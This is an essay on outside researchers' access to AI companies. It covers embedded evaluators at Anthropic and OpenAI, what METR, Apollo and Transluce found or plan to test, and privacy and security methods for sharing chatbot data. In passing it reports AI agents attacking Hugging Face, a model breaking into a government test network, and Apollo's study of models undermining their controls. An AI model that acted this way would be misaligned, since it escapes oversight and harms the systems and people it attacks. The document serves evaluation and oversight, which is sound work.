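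The academics registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before they analysed the data, so that nobody could leave out an unwelcome result unnoticed. They had the final say over the analysis and the text of each paper. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, but it had publicly agreed not to block a paper because of its findings. The company paid for recruitment and data collection but did not pay the academics.

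No outsider could have run the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) without Meta. The experiment replaced the usual ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part over three months. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

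Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison observed the whole project. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model for later ones. Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data. They also knew what data existed, while the academics could request only the data they knew about.

A year later, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) made a more specific criticism in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had introduced emergency changes to its ranking system around the election, while the experiment was running, and they estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than usual, and the ordinary ranking system might have looked worse. Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had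 already warned that a different algorithm could have given different results.

That reply is partly fair, since the paper accurately reported what happened under the system in use. But readers could easily take the result to apply to Facebook's algorithm in general. The safeguards kept Meta from suppressing a finding but not from changing the product during the study. A study of a chatbot would have the same weakness.

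### The promises of September 2026

Until recently, outsiders who tested AI models usually saw a finished version shortly before release. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such tests could confirm its safety claims and catch what it had missed. The limits of this approach became clear in 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and that the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors the model.

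In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would report incidents, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

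The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that do this work, answered with an open letter on 18 September. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- direct contact with the company's board
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation
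- several evaluators in each company, with different specialities and points of view

Dozens of people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's members had an interest in the outcome because some of them would be the evaluators. The conditions are still sensible, and readers can judge the later agreements by them.

OpenAI published its own terms four days after the letter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

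### METR at Anthropic

The first detailed result came from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. METR had already worked with several companies on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies shared their most capable internal models for the report and approved which private information METR could disclose.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year of work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

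METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. One of METR's measures was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the calculation. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

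Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

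In a second paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that cared only about being asked to do another review might have left that out.

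The public cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. That reason is serious in a report about AI progress becoming dangerously fast, but a company protecting its lead would also give it.

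On 27 November, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote.

Anthropic meanwhile said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them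 as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

These terms restrict Anthropic more than those for the November report, from which it could remove any non-public information. This is probably because METR had begun the assessment for that report two months before the announcement. METR's next report should show whether it can publish more evidence under the narrower categories.

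### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task.

Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team aims to find out whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it.

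METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve individually, have six weeks from early December to examine some of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is purely internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether it received it. Transluce controls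 the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, and it may not publish results about internal models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

Apollo also can't freely publish what OpenAI's staff tell it. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings. This protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it makes staff less useful as a source on matters that nobody wrote down.

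Transluce says its access is not "employee-level", and critics had expected more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

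OpenAI answered that there are no established standards for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. The current pilot is not what Altman promised and does not meet the Forum's condition of equal access with internal assessors, though a short pilot is a reasonable way to begin something new. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned the limits may prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

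### The terms compared

The table sets these arrangements beside the EU's right to non-public data, which is the closest legal equivalent.

| | METR at Anthropic (October terms) | OpenAI's pilot | Article 40(4) of the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training records and internal tests | Data named in a reasoned request |
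| Who chooses the question | Apparently METR, within the subject of risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI and each organisation agree on a scope | The researchers, if they study a systemic risk in the EU |
| Who publishes | METR, after Anthropic removes information in set categories | Each organisation, after OpenAI's redactions | The researchers, who must make their results public |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Varies; Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers its computing costs | The researchers, from their own funding |
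| Who can end it | Anthropic | It ends after a fixed period unless OpenAI agrees to more | The regulator or a court, not the company alone |

Critics of the Anthropic arrangement concentrate on the last row. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges quotes METR's statement that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff. METR says that it is funded by donations and has never accepted money from an AI company, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers.

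After Gyges wrote, METR published findings that contradicted Anthropic on the warning threshold, which counts against the charge that METR is too close to the company. The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their questions, because the law put them there. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision therefore supports a legal right more than a voluntary promise.

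### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the remaining difficulty in its title, since an evaluator with full access may still give the public only an opinion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing makes sense when there are settled standards to audit against, and that there are none yet for the risk of losing control of AI. She also argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks evaluators should work like scientists, proposing hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but would not have to accept the evaluators' judgement on difficult questions.

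Cotra gives three reasons. Other companies could copy a safety measure that worked, since companies learn from one another mainly through published research. Scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from faster AI, could join the debate over standards. And anyone could tell a thorough evaluator from a friendly one. She concedes that METR does not fully meet her own standard. Its report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

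METR's Anthropic report was heavily redacted, but readers can still assess some of its findings. They can see that the benchmark estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and METR offers two explanations for the gap. They cannot assess the judgement that AI caused 80% of the acceleration if Anthropic removed the evidence for it. METR did list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

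Some further steps would require little of the companies. Evaluators could register their questions and methods before starting, as the academics did in the Meta study, and companies could record any change they made to a model during an assessment. A second outside team, under the same duty of secrecy, could examine the unredacted evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Such a review of METR's estimate would be more useful to the British committee than another assurance from Anthropic.

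### What a promise can and cannot replace

Voluntary arrangements are much faster. METR published its findings one week after finishing eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, while researchers who use the DSA can wait nearly eight months just to see the data.

Access granted by companies can also go deeper than access under Article 40, which was written for services with millions of users and would be poorly suited to studying an unreleased model or a training run. A vetted researcher receives files and documentation, while an embedded evaluator can ask the person who made a chart why it jumps in June, and may learn about a dataset that no catalogue lists. Wagner's complaint that outsiders do not know what to ask for applies more to a researcher filling in a form in another country than to six people working in the company's offices.

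But companies have so far granted this access for only a narrow set of subjects. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and METR's work at Anthropic concerns research speed and the risks of automating it. These subjects are important, and the companies may know best where outside help is urgent. But none of the assessments would check OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users, and a psychiatrist who wants to check it has no pilot to join. Under the DSA, she could at least choose that question herself if ChatGPT's designation turns out to cover ordinary conversations.

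A researcher applying under the DSA would also know what she had to prove, because the law sets the same conditions for every applicant and the regulator must explain a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators themselves, mostly organisations they had worked with before. These were good choices, since few groups have the necessary skills, but a competent critic whom neither company likes has no way to insist on being considered.

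The greatest weakness of access by permission is that the company can end it, as researchers who relied on Twitter and CrowdTangle found out. Anthropic describes its arrangement with METR as ongoing and may well continue it for years, but a new chief executive or a damaging report could lead the company to end it. A government can also interrupt such access, as the White House did to the British institute. Researchers can lose a legal right too if the law is repealed or not enforced, but a company cannot bring about either on its own.

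Permission therefore cannot replace a legal right for research on harms to users, which needs the same measurements year after year and researchers the company did not choose. For models still in development, no existing law gives independent researchers access as good as METR's, so researchers would learn less if they refused such offers until they had a legal right. Embedded evaluators could also make the legal right more useful. AlgorithmWatch had to guess which records Google keeps. If evaluators were allowed to publish a list of the kinds of records a company holds, without their contents, outside researchers could ask for the right ones by name.

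## How can private conversations be studied without exposing the people in them?

A company could list the kinds of records it holds without revealing anything about its users, but researchers who want to measure how often a chatbot encourages delusions need the conversations themselves or data derived from them. Those conversations include some of the most private things people write.

### Why removing names is not enough

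People may tell a chatbot about an affair or a drinking problem because they expect nobody else to read it, whereas they write social media posts for an audience and leave things out. They also paste in whole documents, such as medical letters and contracts, and write about partners, children and colleagues, who never agreed to appear in anyone's records.

A company can delete names and addresses from a conversation, but the remaining details may still identify someone. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she teaches in a certain town, has twins and is getting divorced. The town might have 200 teachers, six of them with twins and only one of those getting divorced. Her neighbours would recognise her. A stranger could find her through school websites and social media, and a language model could do much of the searching. Linking a nameless record to a particular person is called re-identification.

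People can be easy to identify from their records even after their usernames are removed. In August 2006, AOL, then a large American internet company, put three months of search records online for researchers, covering about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people. It had replaced each username with a number. Within days, two New York Times reporters worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in her neighbourhood and several people with the surname Arnold. AOL withdrew the file after about three days, but other people had already copied it.

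Arnold had also searched for several illnesses, and she told the reporters that she often looked these up for friends. Anyone who recognised her in the file could therefore have drawn false conclusions about her health, and a researcher could have wrongly counted her as a patient.

The reporters found her because AOL gave all her searches the same number. Without those numbers she would have been much safer, but researchers could not have told whether twenty searches about suicide came from twenty people or from one person in a crisis.

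### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A US court has ordered OpenAI to give outsiders far more conversations than any independent researcher is known to have received. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors filed similar suits. The news organisations wanted the ChatGPT conversations to see how often it reproduced their articles.

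The news publishers suing OpenAI first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI offered 20 million and said that anonymising them would take about 12 weeks. These were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and university accounts and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

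OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample, arguing that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones. It proposed to search for those itself, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. This would have protected users better, but the plaintiffs could not have counted the relevant conversations that OpenAI's search missed. Researchers have the same problem when a company gives them only the conversations its classifier has flagged.

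In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat records. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), citing the legal scholar Paul Ohm's article on the failure of anonymisation. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in early January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had found sufficient: a sample of 20 million instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order controlling how the parties could use the records.

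Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or even told the users, and that anonymisation might not protect them. Both points are fair, but the protective order makes this disclosure very different from AOL's release, because the court can punish a lawyer who leaks a conversation, while AOL had no control over anyone who downloaded its file.

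The next dispute was about how much OpenAI had redacted. On 15 January Wang called the volume "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the redactions quickly and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

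In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for "hiding and destroying evidence", in the words of a lawyer quoted in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The main accusations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, are that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and for two years concealed tools for searching its training data and ChatGPT's output. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the plaintiffs rely on testimony from an OpenAI engineer, who allegedly revealed that the company had assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the Times sued. If so, it is hard to believe that preparing 20 million was as great a burden as OpenAI said.

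The court does not appear to have ruled on these accusations by early December 2026. As of 2 November, it had also not decided the main question, whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to train its models on the articles (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations would be very useful for research on harms. If conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs were as common on ChatGPT as Sharma and colleagues found them to be on Claude, the sample would include about 15,000 of them. But the court ordered OpenAI to produce the sample for a copyright case, so researchers can't just get a copy from the Times's lawyers.

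### Removing identifiers

The cheapest protection is software that deletes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details or replaces them with labels. It always misses some. If one in ten of 20 million conversations contained a name, and the software caught 99% of those names, 20,000 conversations would still have one.

Stricter software for removing identifiers misses fewer names but also removes more of what researchers need. Someone checking whether a chatbot sent voters to the right polling station needs to know the place and date, while someone studying how a chatbot responds to despair can usually do without them. Removing identifiers therefore works well for studying how conversations develop and how chatbots reply, provided that only a few people read the conversations and they have promised confidentiality. It is a poor justification for publishing a random sample of a service's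 conversations, because the users have not agreed and the company can't take the file back once it is public.

In the EU, replacing a name with a code number does not by itself make data anonymous. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Under the draft, researchers should use anonymous data if it is enough for their purpose, and otherwise data with the identifying details replaced or held separately. They may use directly identifying data only where the research strictly requires it.

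### Summaries of grouped conversations

A company can also keep the conversations private and release only descriptions of what large groups of them have in common. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Other software groups similar summaries. The model then writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups that come from too few conversations or users. A final check looks for any remaining private information.

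An outsider might learn what share of conversations are about cutting salt to lower blood pressure. Summaries like this can show what people use a chatbot for, how that changes over time, and sometimes a use nobody had thought to look for. Once a company has built the system that produces them, it can publish new results at little cost.

Summaries of grouped conversations are likely to miss rare harms. If each group had to contain at least 1,000 conversations, a harm found in 760 out of a million (0.076%) would be too rare to have its own group. The system would drop those conversations or merge them into a larger group. For example, it might group the conversations of the man who poisoned himself with bromide with those of people reducing their salt, and readers of the summary would not know his were there.

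Readers also have to trust the model's descriptions. If the model describes a user's delusion about a government plot as a "discussion of surveillance", researchers counting delusions will miss it. Outsiders can't detect such errors without seeing some of the conversations.

### Secure processing environments

National statistics offices have long let approved researchers analyse detailed tax and census records in secure processing environments, but not take the records away.

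Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot's replies become more dangerous as a conversation gets longer. They log in, usually from an approved computer or room, to a system that has no open internet connection and doesn't let them copy conversations to their own laptops. They read a sample, write a program to classify the rest, and produce a graph. Before releasing the graph, a staff member checks that it could not identify anyone, for example by making sure that every number in it represents at least ten people.

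Researchers can still study most of their questions about chatbot harms with this protection in place. The team can follow one person over several months, read conversations that a classifier failed to flag, and compare what the user asked with what the chatbot answered. With permission, it could also link the conversations to medical records.

The method is expensive because someone has to run the system, check the results and train the researchers. Studies of chatbots also need powerful computers inside the environment. Teams that would normally use a commercial model to classify conversations can't send the text outside the system, so they have to install an open model and the chips to run it. The Digital Services Act (DSA) already makes applicants prove that they can keep data secure, and many universities would need outside help to do it.

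It also matters who runs the computing environment where researchers study the conversations. A company that runs it does not have to give anyone copies of its users' conversations, but may be able to watch what the researchers search for. Researchers are more independent if a public body runs it, but that creates a second copy of the data that could be stolen.

Even in a perfectly secure system, researchers can read the conversations, and one of them may recognise a neighbour. Confidentiality agreements and penalties can discourage the researcher from telling anyone, but the neighbour has still lost some privacy. The team also usually can't quote a striking conversation in full in its publications, so readers have to trust the team's description.

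### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects published results by adding random noise to them. It puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone could learn about one person from the result, whatever else they already know.

Let D and D′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one contains a particular person and the other does not. A procedure M for producing a published result is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

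P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore can't tell with any confidence whether that person was in the data.

Adding or removing one person changes a count of people by at most one. To protect such a count, a company can add a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of this noise is:

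√2 / ε = 1.414 / 0.1 ≈ 14

Take the 150 users with signs of suicidal planning expected in a random sample of 100,000. The noise will usually move the published figure by less than 30 in either direction:

| True count | Published figure in 95 of 100 cases, ε = 0.1 | Published figure in 95 of 100 cases, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −25 to 35 | 2 to 8 |
| 15 | −15 to 45 | 12 to 18 |
| 150 | 120 to 180 | 147 to 153 |
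| 1,500 | 1,470 to 1,530 | 1,497 to 1,503 |

At ε = 0.1, the count of 150 remains usable. Sampling alone gives it a variance of about 150, and the noise adds 200, which raises the standard deviation from about 12 to about 19 (√350). A classifier's false alarms could easily distort the count more than the noise does.

Suppose five of the 150 are teenagers who speak a minority language. The published figure for them will be below zero about 30% of the time, and a group with no cases would produce a figure of 5 or more just as often. A researcher could not tell whether these teenagers were unusually safe or in serious danger.

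Asking more questions makes this worse, because each published result reveals a little more and the values of ε add up. If a company sets a total limit of 0.1 and divides it equally among ten different breakdowns of the same users, each gets ε = 0.01. This raises the standard deviation to 141, which makes even the count of 150 useless.

Counts of conversations need more noise than counts of people. If one user can contribute up to 100 conversations, removing that user can change the total by 100, so the noise must be 100 times as large. The company could count only a few conversations per person, but that would discard most of the records of the heaviest users, who are often the people that studies of dependence focus on.

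But the noise does not grow with the number of users. A group with five cases in a sample of 100,000 would have about 40,000 among 800 million users, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 would hardly affect that count. An AI company that can run its classifier on all its records could publish well-protected figures for many small groups that a sample would miss.

That doesn't help groups that are small in the whole population, such as people with a rare disease in one country. Their members are also the easiest to recognise, so reducing the noise would expose the people who most need protection. A company could combine a year's data into one figure, so that five new cases a month would give a count of 60, which is still imprecise but better than nothing. Otherwise researchers would do better to ask members for their consent, or to study their records in a secure processing environment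 and publish findings that don't depend on exact counts.

Differential privacy is best for measuring how common a harm is and whether it is increasing. It can't show a researcher what the chatbot said or let anyone check whether the classifier was right.

### Social Science One

Social Science One, the best-known attempt to give researchers company data protected by differential privacy, went badly, partly for reasons unrelated to the noise this method adds. It began in April 2018, when Facebook was under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford arranged for Facebook to share data on the links people posted, and charitable foundations agreed to pay for the research.

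Researchers expected the data within months. Facebook's engineers and lawyers struggled to find a way to release it that they considered safe, and in 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. The main dataset arrived in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web addresses and showed how many people had viewed, clicked on or shared each one, but the figures included added noise. Researchers could study popular links well enough, but the noise could be larger than the true counts for less popular ones, especially when researchers divided the viewers by age or country.

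In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that figures in Facebook's files did not match a report the company had published on its most viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the files left out about half of its American users, those who had not engaged enough with political pages for it to estimate their politics. Studies of how Americans encountered news had therefore relied on an unusually political half of the users. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

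Differential privacy had worked as intended, since it protects the people in the data and does not ensure that the data are complete. But nobody outside Facebook could inspect the original records, and the mistake went unnoticed for a year and a half. A researcher who receives only protected figures on ChatGPT would also be unable to check them against the original records. One remedy is to let a few auditors compare the figures with the raw records in a secure processing environment before other researchers use them.

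### What the EU's data protection authorities have said

Researchers applying under the DSA must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and many hoped the EDPB would explain how to do both. On 17 September 2026, the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines cover advertising, recommendations, the protection of minors and other subjects, but give no guidance on Article 40. Some respondents to the consultation had pointed out this gap, and the EDPB (2026) replied in its consultation report that it would address Article 40 separately.

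Under the guidelines, Digital Services Coordinators and data protection authorities should consult each other when one of them examines conduct that falls under the other's law. If OpenAI said the GDPR prevented it from complying with a reasoned request, the Irish media regulator would need the data protection authority's view. Consulting it might delay the decision but make it easier to defend in court.

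For now, the closest substitute is the draft advice on research, which is fairly encouraging. The EDPB presumes that using existing data for genuine scientific research is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it, though researchers still need a lawful basis. Using health data also requires either authorisation in EU or national law, with suitable safeguards, or the explicit consent of the people concerned. Conversations about suicidal thoughts would presumably count as health data, and researchers could not ask 256,000 randomly chosen users for consent without losing many of them from the sample. Guidance on Article 40 could therefore help most by clarifying whether the DSA itself provides the necessary authorisation.

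The EDPB has also drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that, under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Researchers in a sealed environment, with no internet and no key to the code numbers, have far fewer ways to identify people than OpenAI does. They might be able to argue that the data are anonymous for them, though a conversation that describes someone's life in detail would weaken the argument.

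The EU has meanwhile gone further in sharing search records with companies than with researchers. Another law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to give rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for and click on. The Board commented on the European Commission's plan for this in May 2026. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Board called the click data highly unique but accepted anonymisation that relies partly on contracts with the recipients. An order followed on 16 July. The Board's chair, Talus (2026), warned that the measures might not be enough in other circumstances. Even so, researchers can reasonably ask why a competitor should receive such records under contract if a university cannot.

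### Is privacy a shield for companies?

Some researchers suspect that companies cite their users' privacy mainly to avoid scrutiny. Their best evidence is from 2021, when Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Facebook said a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official then wrote to the company that the agreement did not prevent good-faith research in the public interest.

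The accusation about OpenAI's 78 million conversations, if true, would support the same suspicion. So would any case where a company freely analyses its users' conversations to improve its product but calls the same analysis an invasion of privacy when outsiders propose it.

Companies can answer that researchers have caused serious privacy failures. AOL released its logs to help academics, and Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through an app built by a Cambridge University psychologist. A company that shares conversations also takes most of the blame if something goes wrong, because users trusted the company and have never heard of the researchers. Users who learned that strangers might read their conversations could stop confiding in a chatbot, even if it was helping them.

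These are good reasons to protect the data, but they rarely justify refusing every form of access. A company acting in good faith could reject a request for raw conversations but offer a secure processing environment, or counts with noise added if those would answer the question. Privacy does not justify withholding sample sizes or a classifier's error rates.

Under the DSA, the regulator makes this judgement instead of the company, and it considers users' privacy when it decides on an application. A company can ask for changes to a reasoned request on two grounds, and privacy is not in itself one of them. But one of the grounds protects "confidential information", and OpenAI might argue that this includes its users' conversations.

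## What are the risks to security and trade secrets?

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company can object to a data request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken the security of its service, even if the data identify no user. AI companies have similar worries about most kinds of outside access. Someone could steal a model's weights, attackers could use a published finding, commercial secrets could reach a competitor, or a rival could pose as a researcher and train a copy of the model on its answers. These dangers come from different kinds of access, so a precaution against one may not prevent another.

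*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the effect of access on model theft as an unanswered question. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a first answer, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. These are some of their ratings:

| What outsiders can use | Theft or copying of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
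|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with the power to change them | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements of how much each kind of access adds to a danger, and don't show how often anything has gone wrong. Google supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues don't argue for secrecy and oppose blanket restrictions.

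The ratings were for access given to people who test models, so they do not cover access to users' conversations. A psychologist who reads ChatGPT conversations in a secure processing environment has no access to the model's weights, so the risk of weight theft is no reason to refuse her.

### Theft of weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company can't take the weights back. For a model with dangerous abilities, losing control of the weights is the worst of the four risks, but it mostly requires white-box access. A study that Hurel and colleagues cite recovered part of a commercial model through its API, but far from all of it.

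The best-known leak from research access happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The damage seems to have been limited. LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, and Meta later published the weights of its successors on purpose. A leak of GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the British institute's best-defended test network, would be much more serious. It is hard to estimate how likely another leak is from this one case, because companies have rarely let outsiders hold the weights of their leading models.

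The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the company's computers and limit how much data can leave them. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 810 gigabytes, would take just under two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the system released only 10 megabytes of results a day, copying the model would take more than 200 years.

Such a limit fails if a thief obtains the password of someone who can lift it. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically when a project ends. Testers need good security too. The AI Security Institute said on 1 October 2026 that it had changed the security of its own evaluations and still had work to do.

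### Structured access

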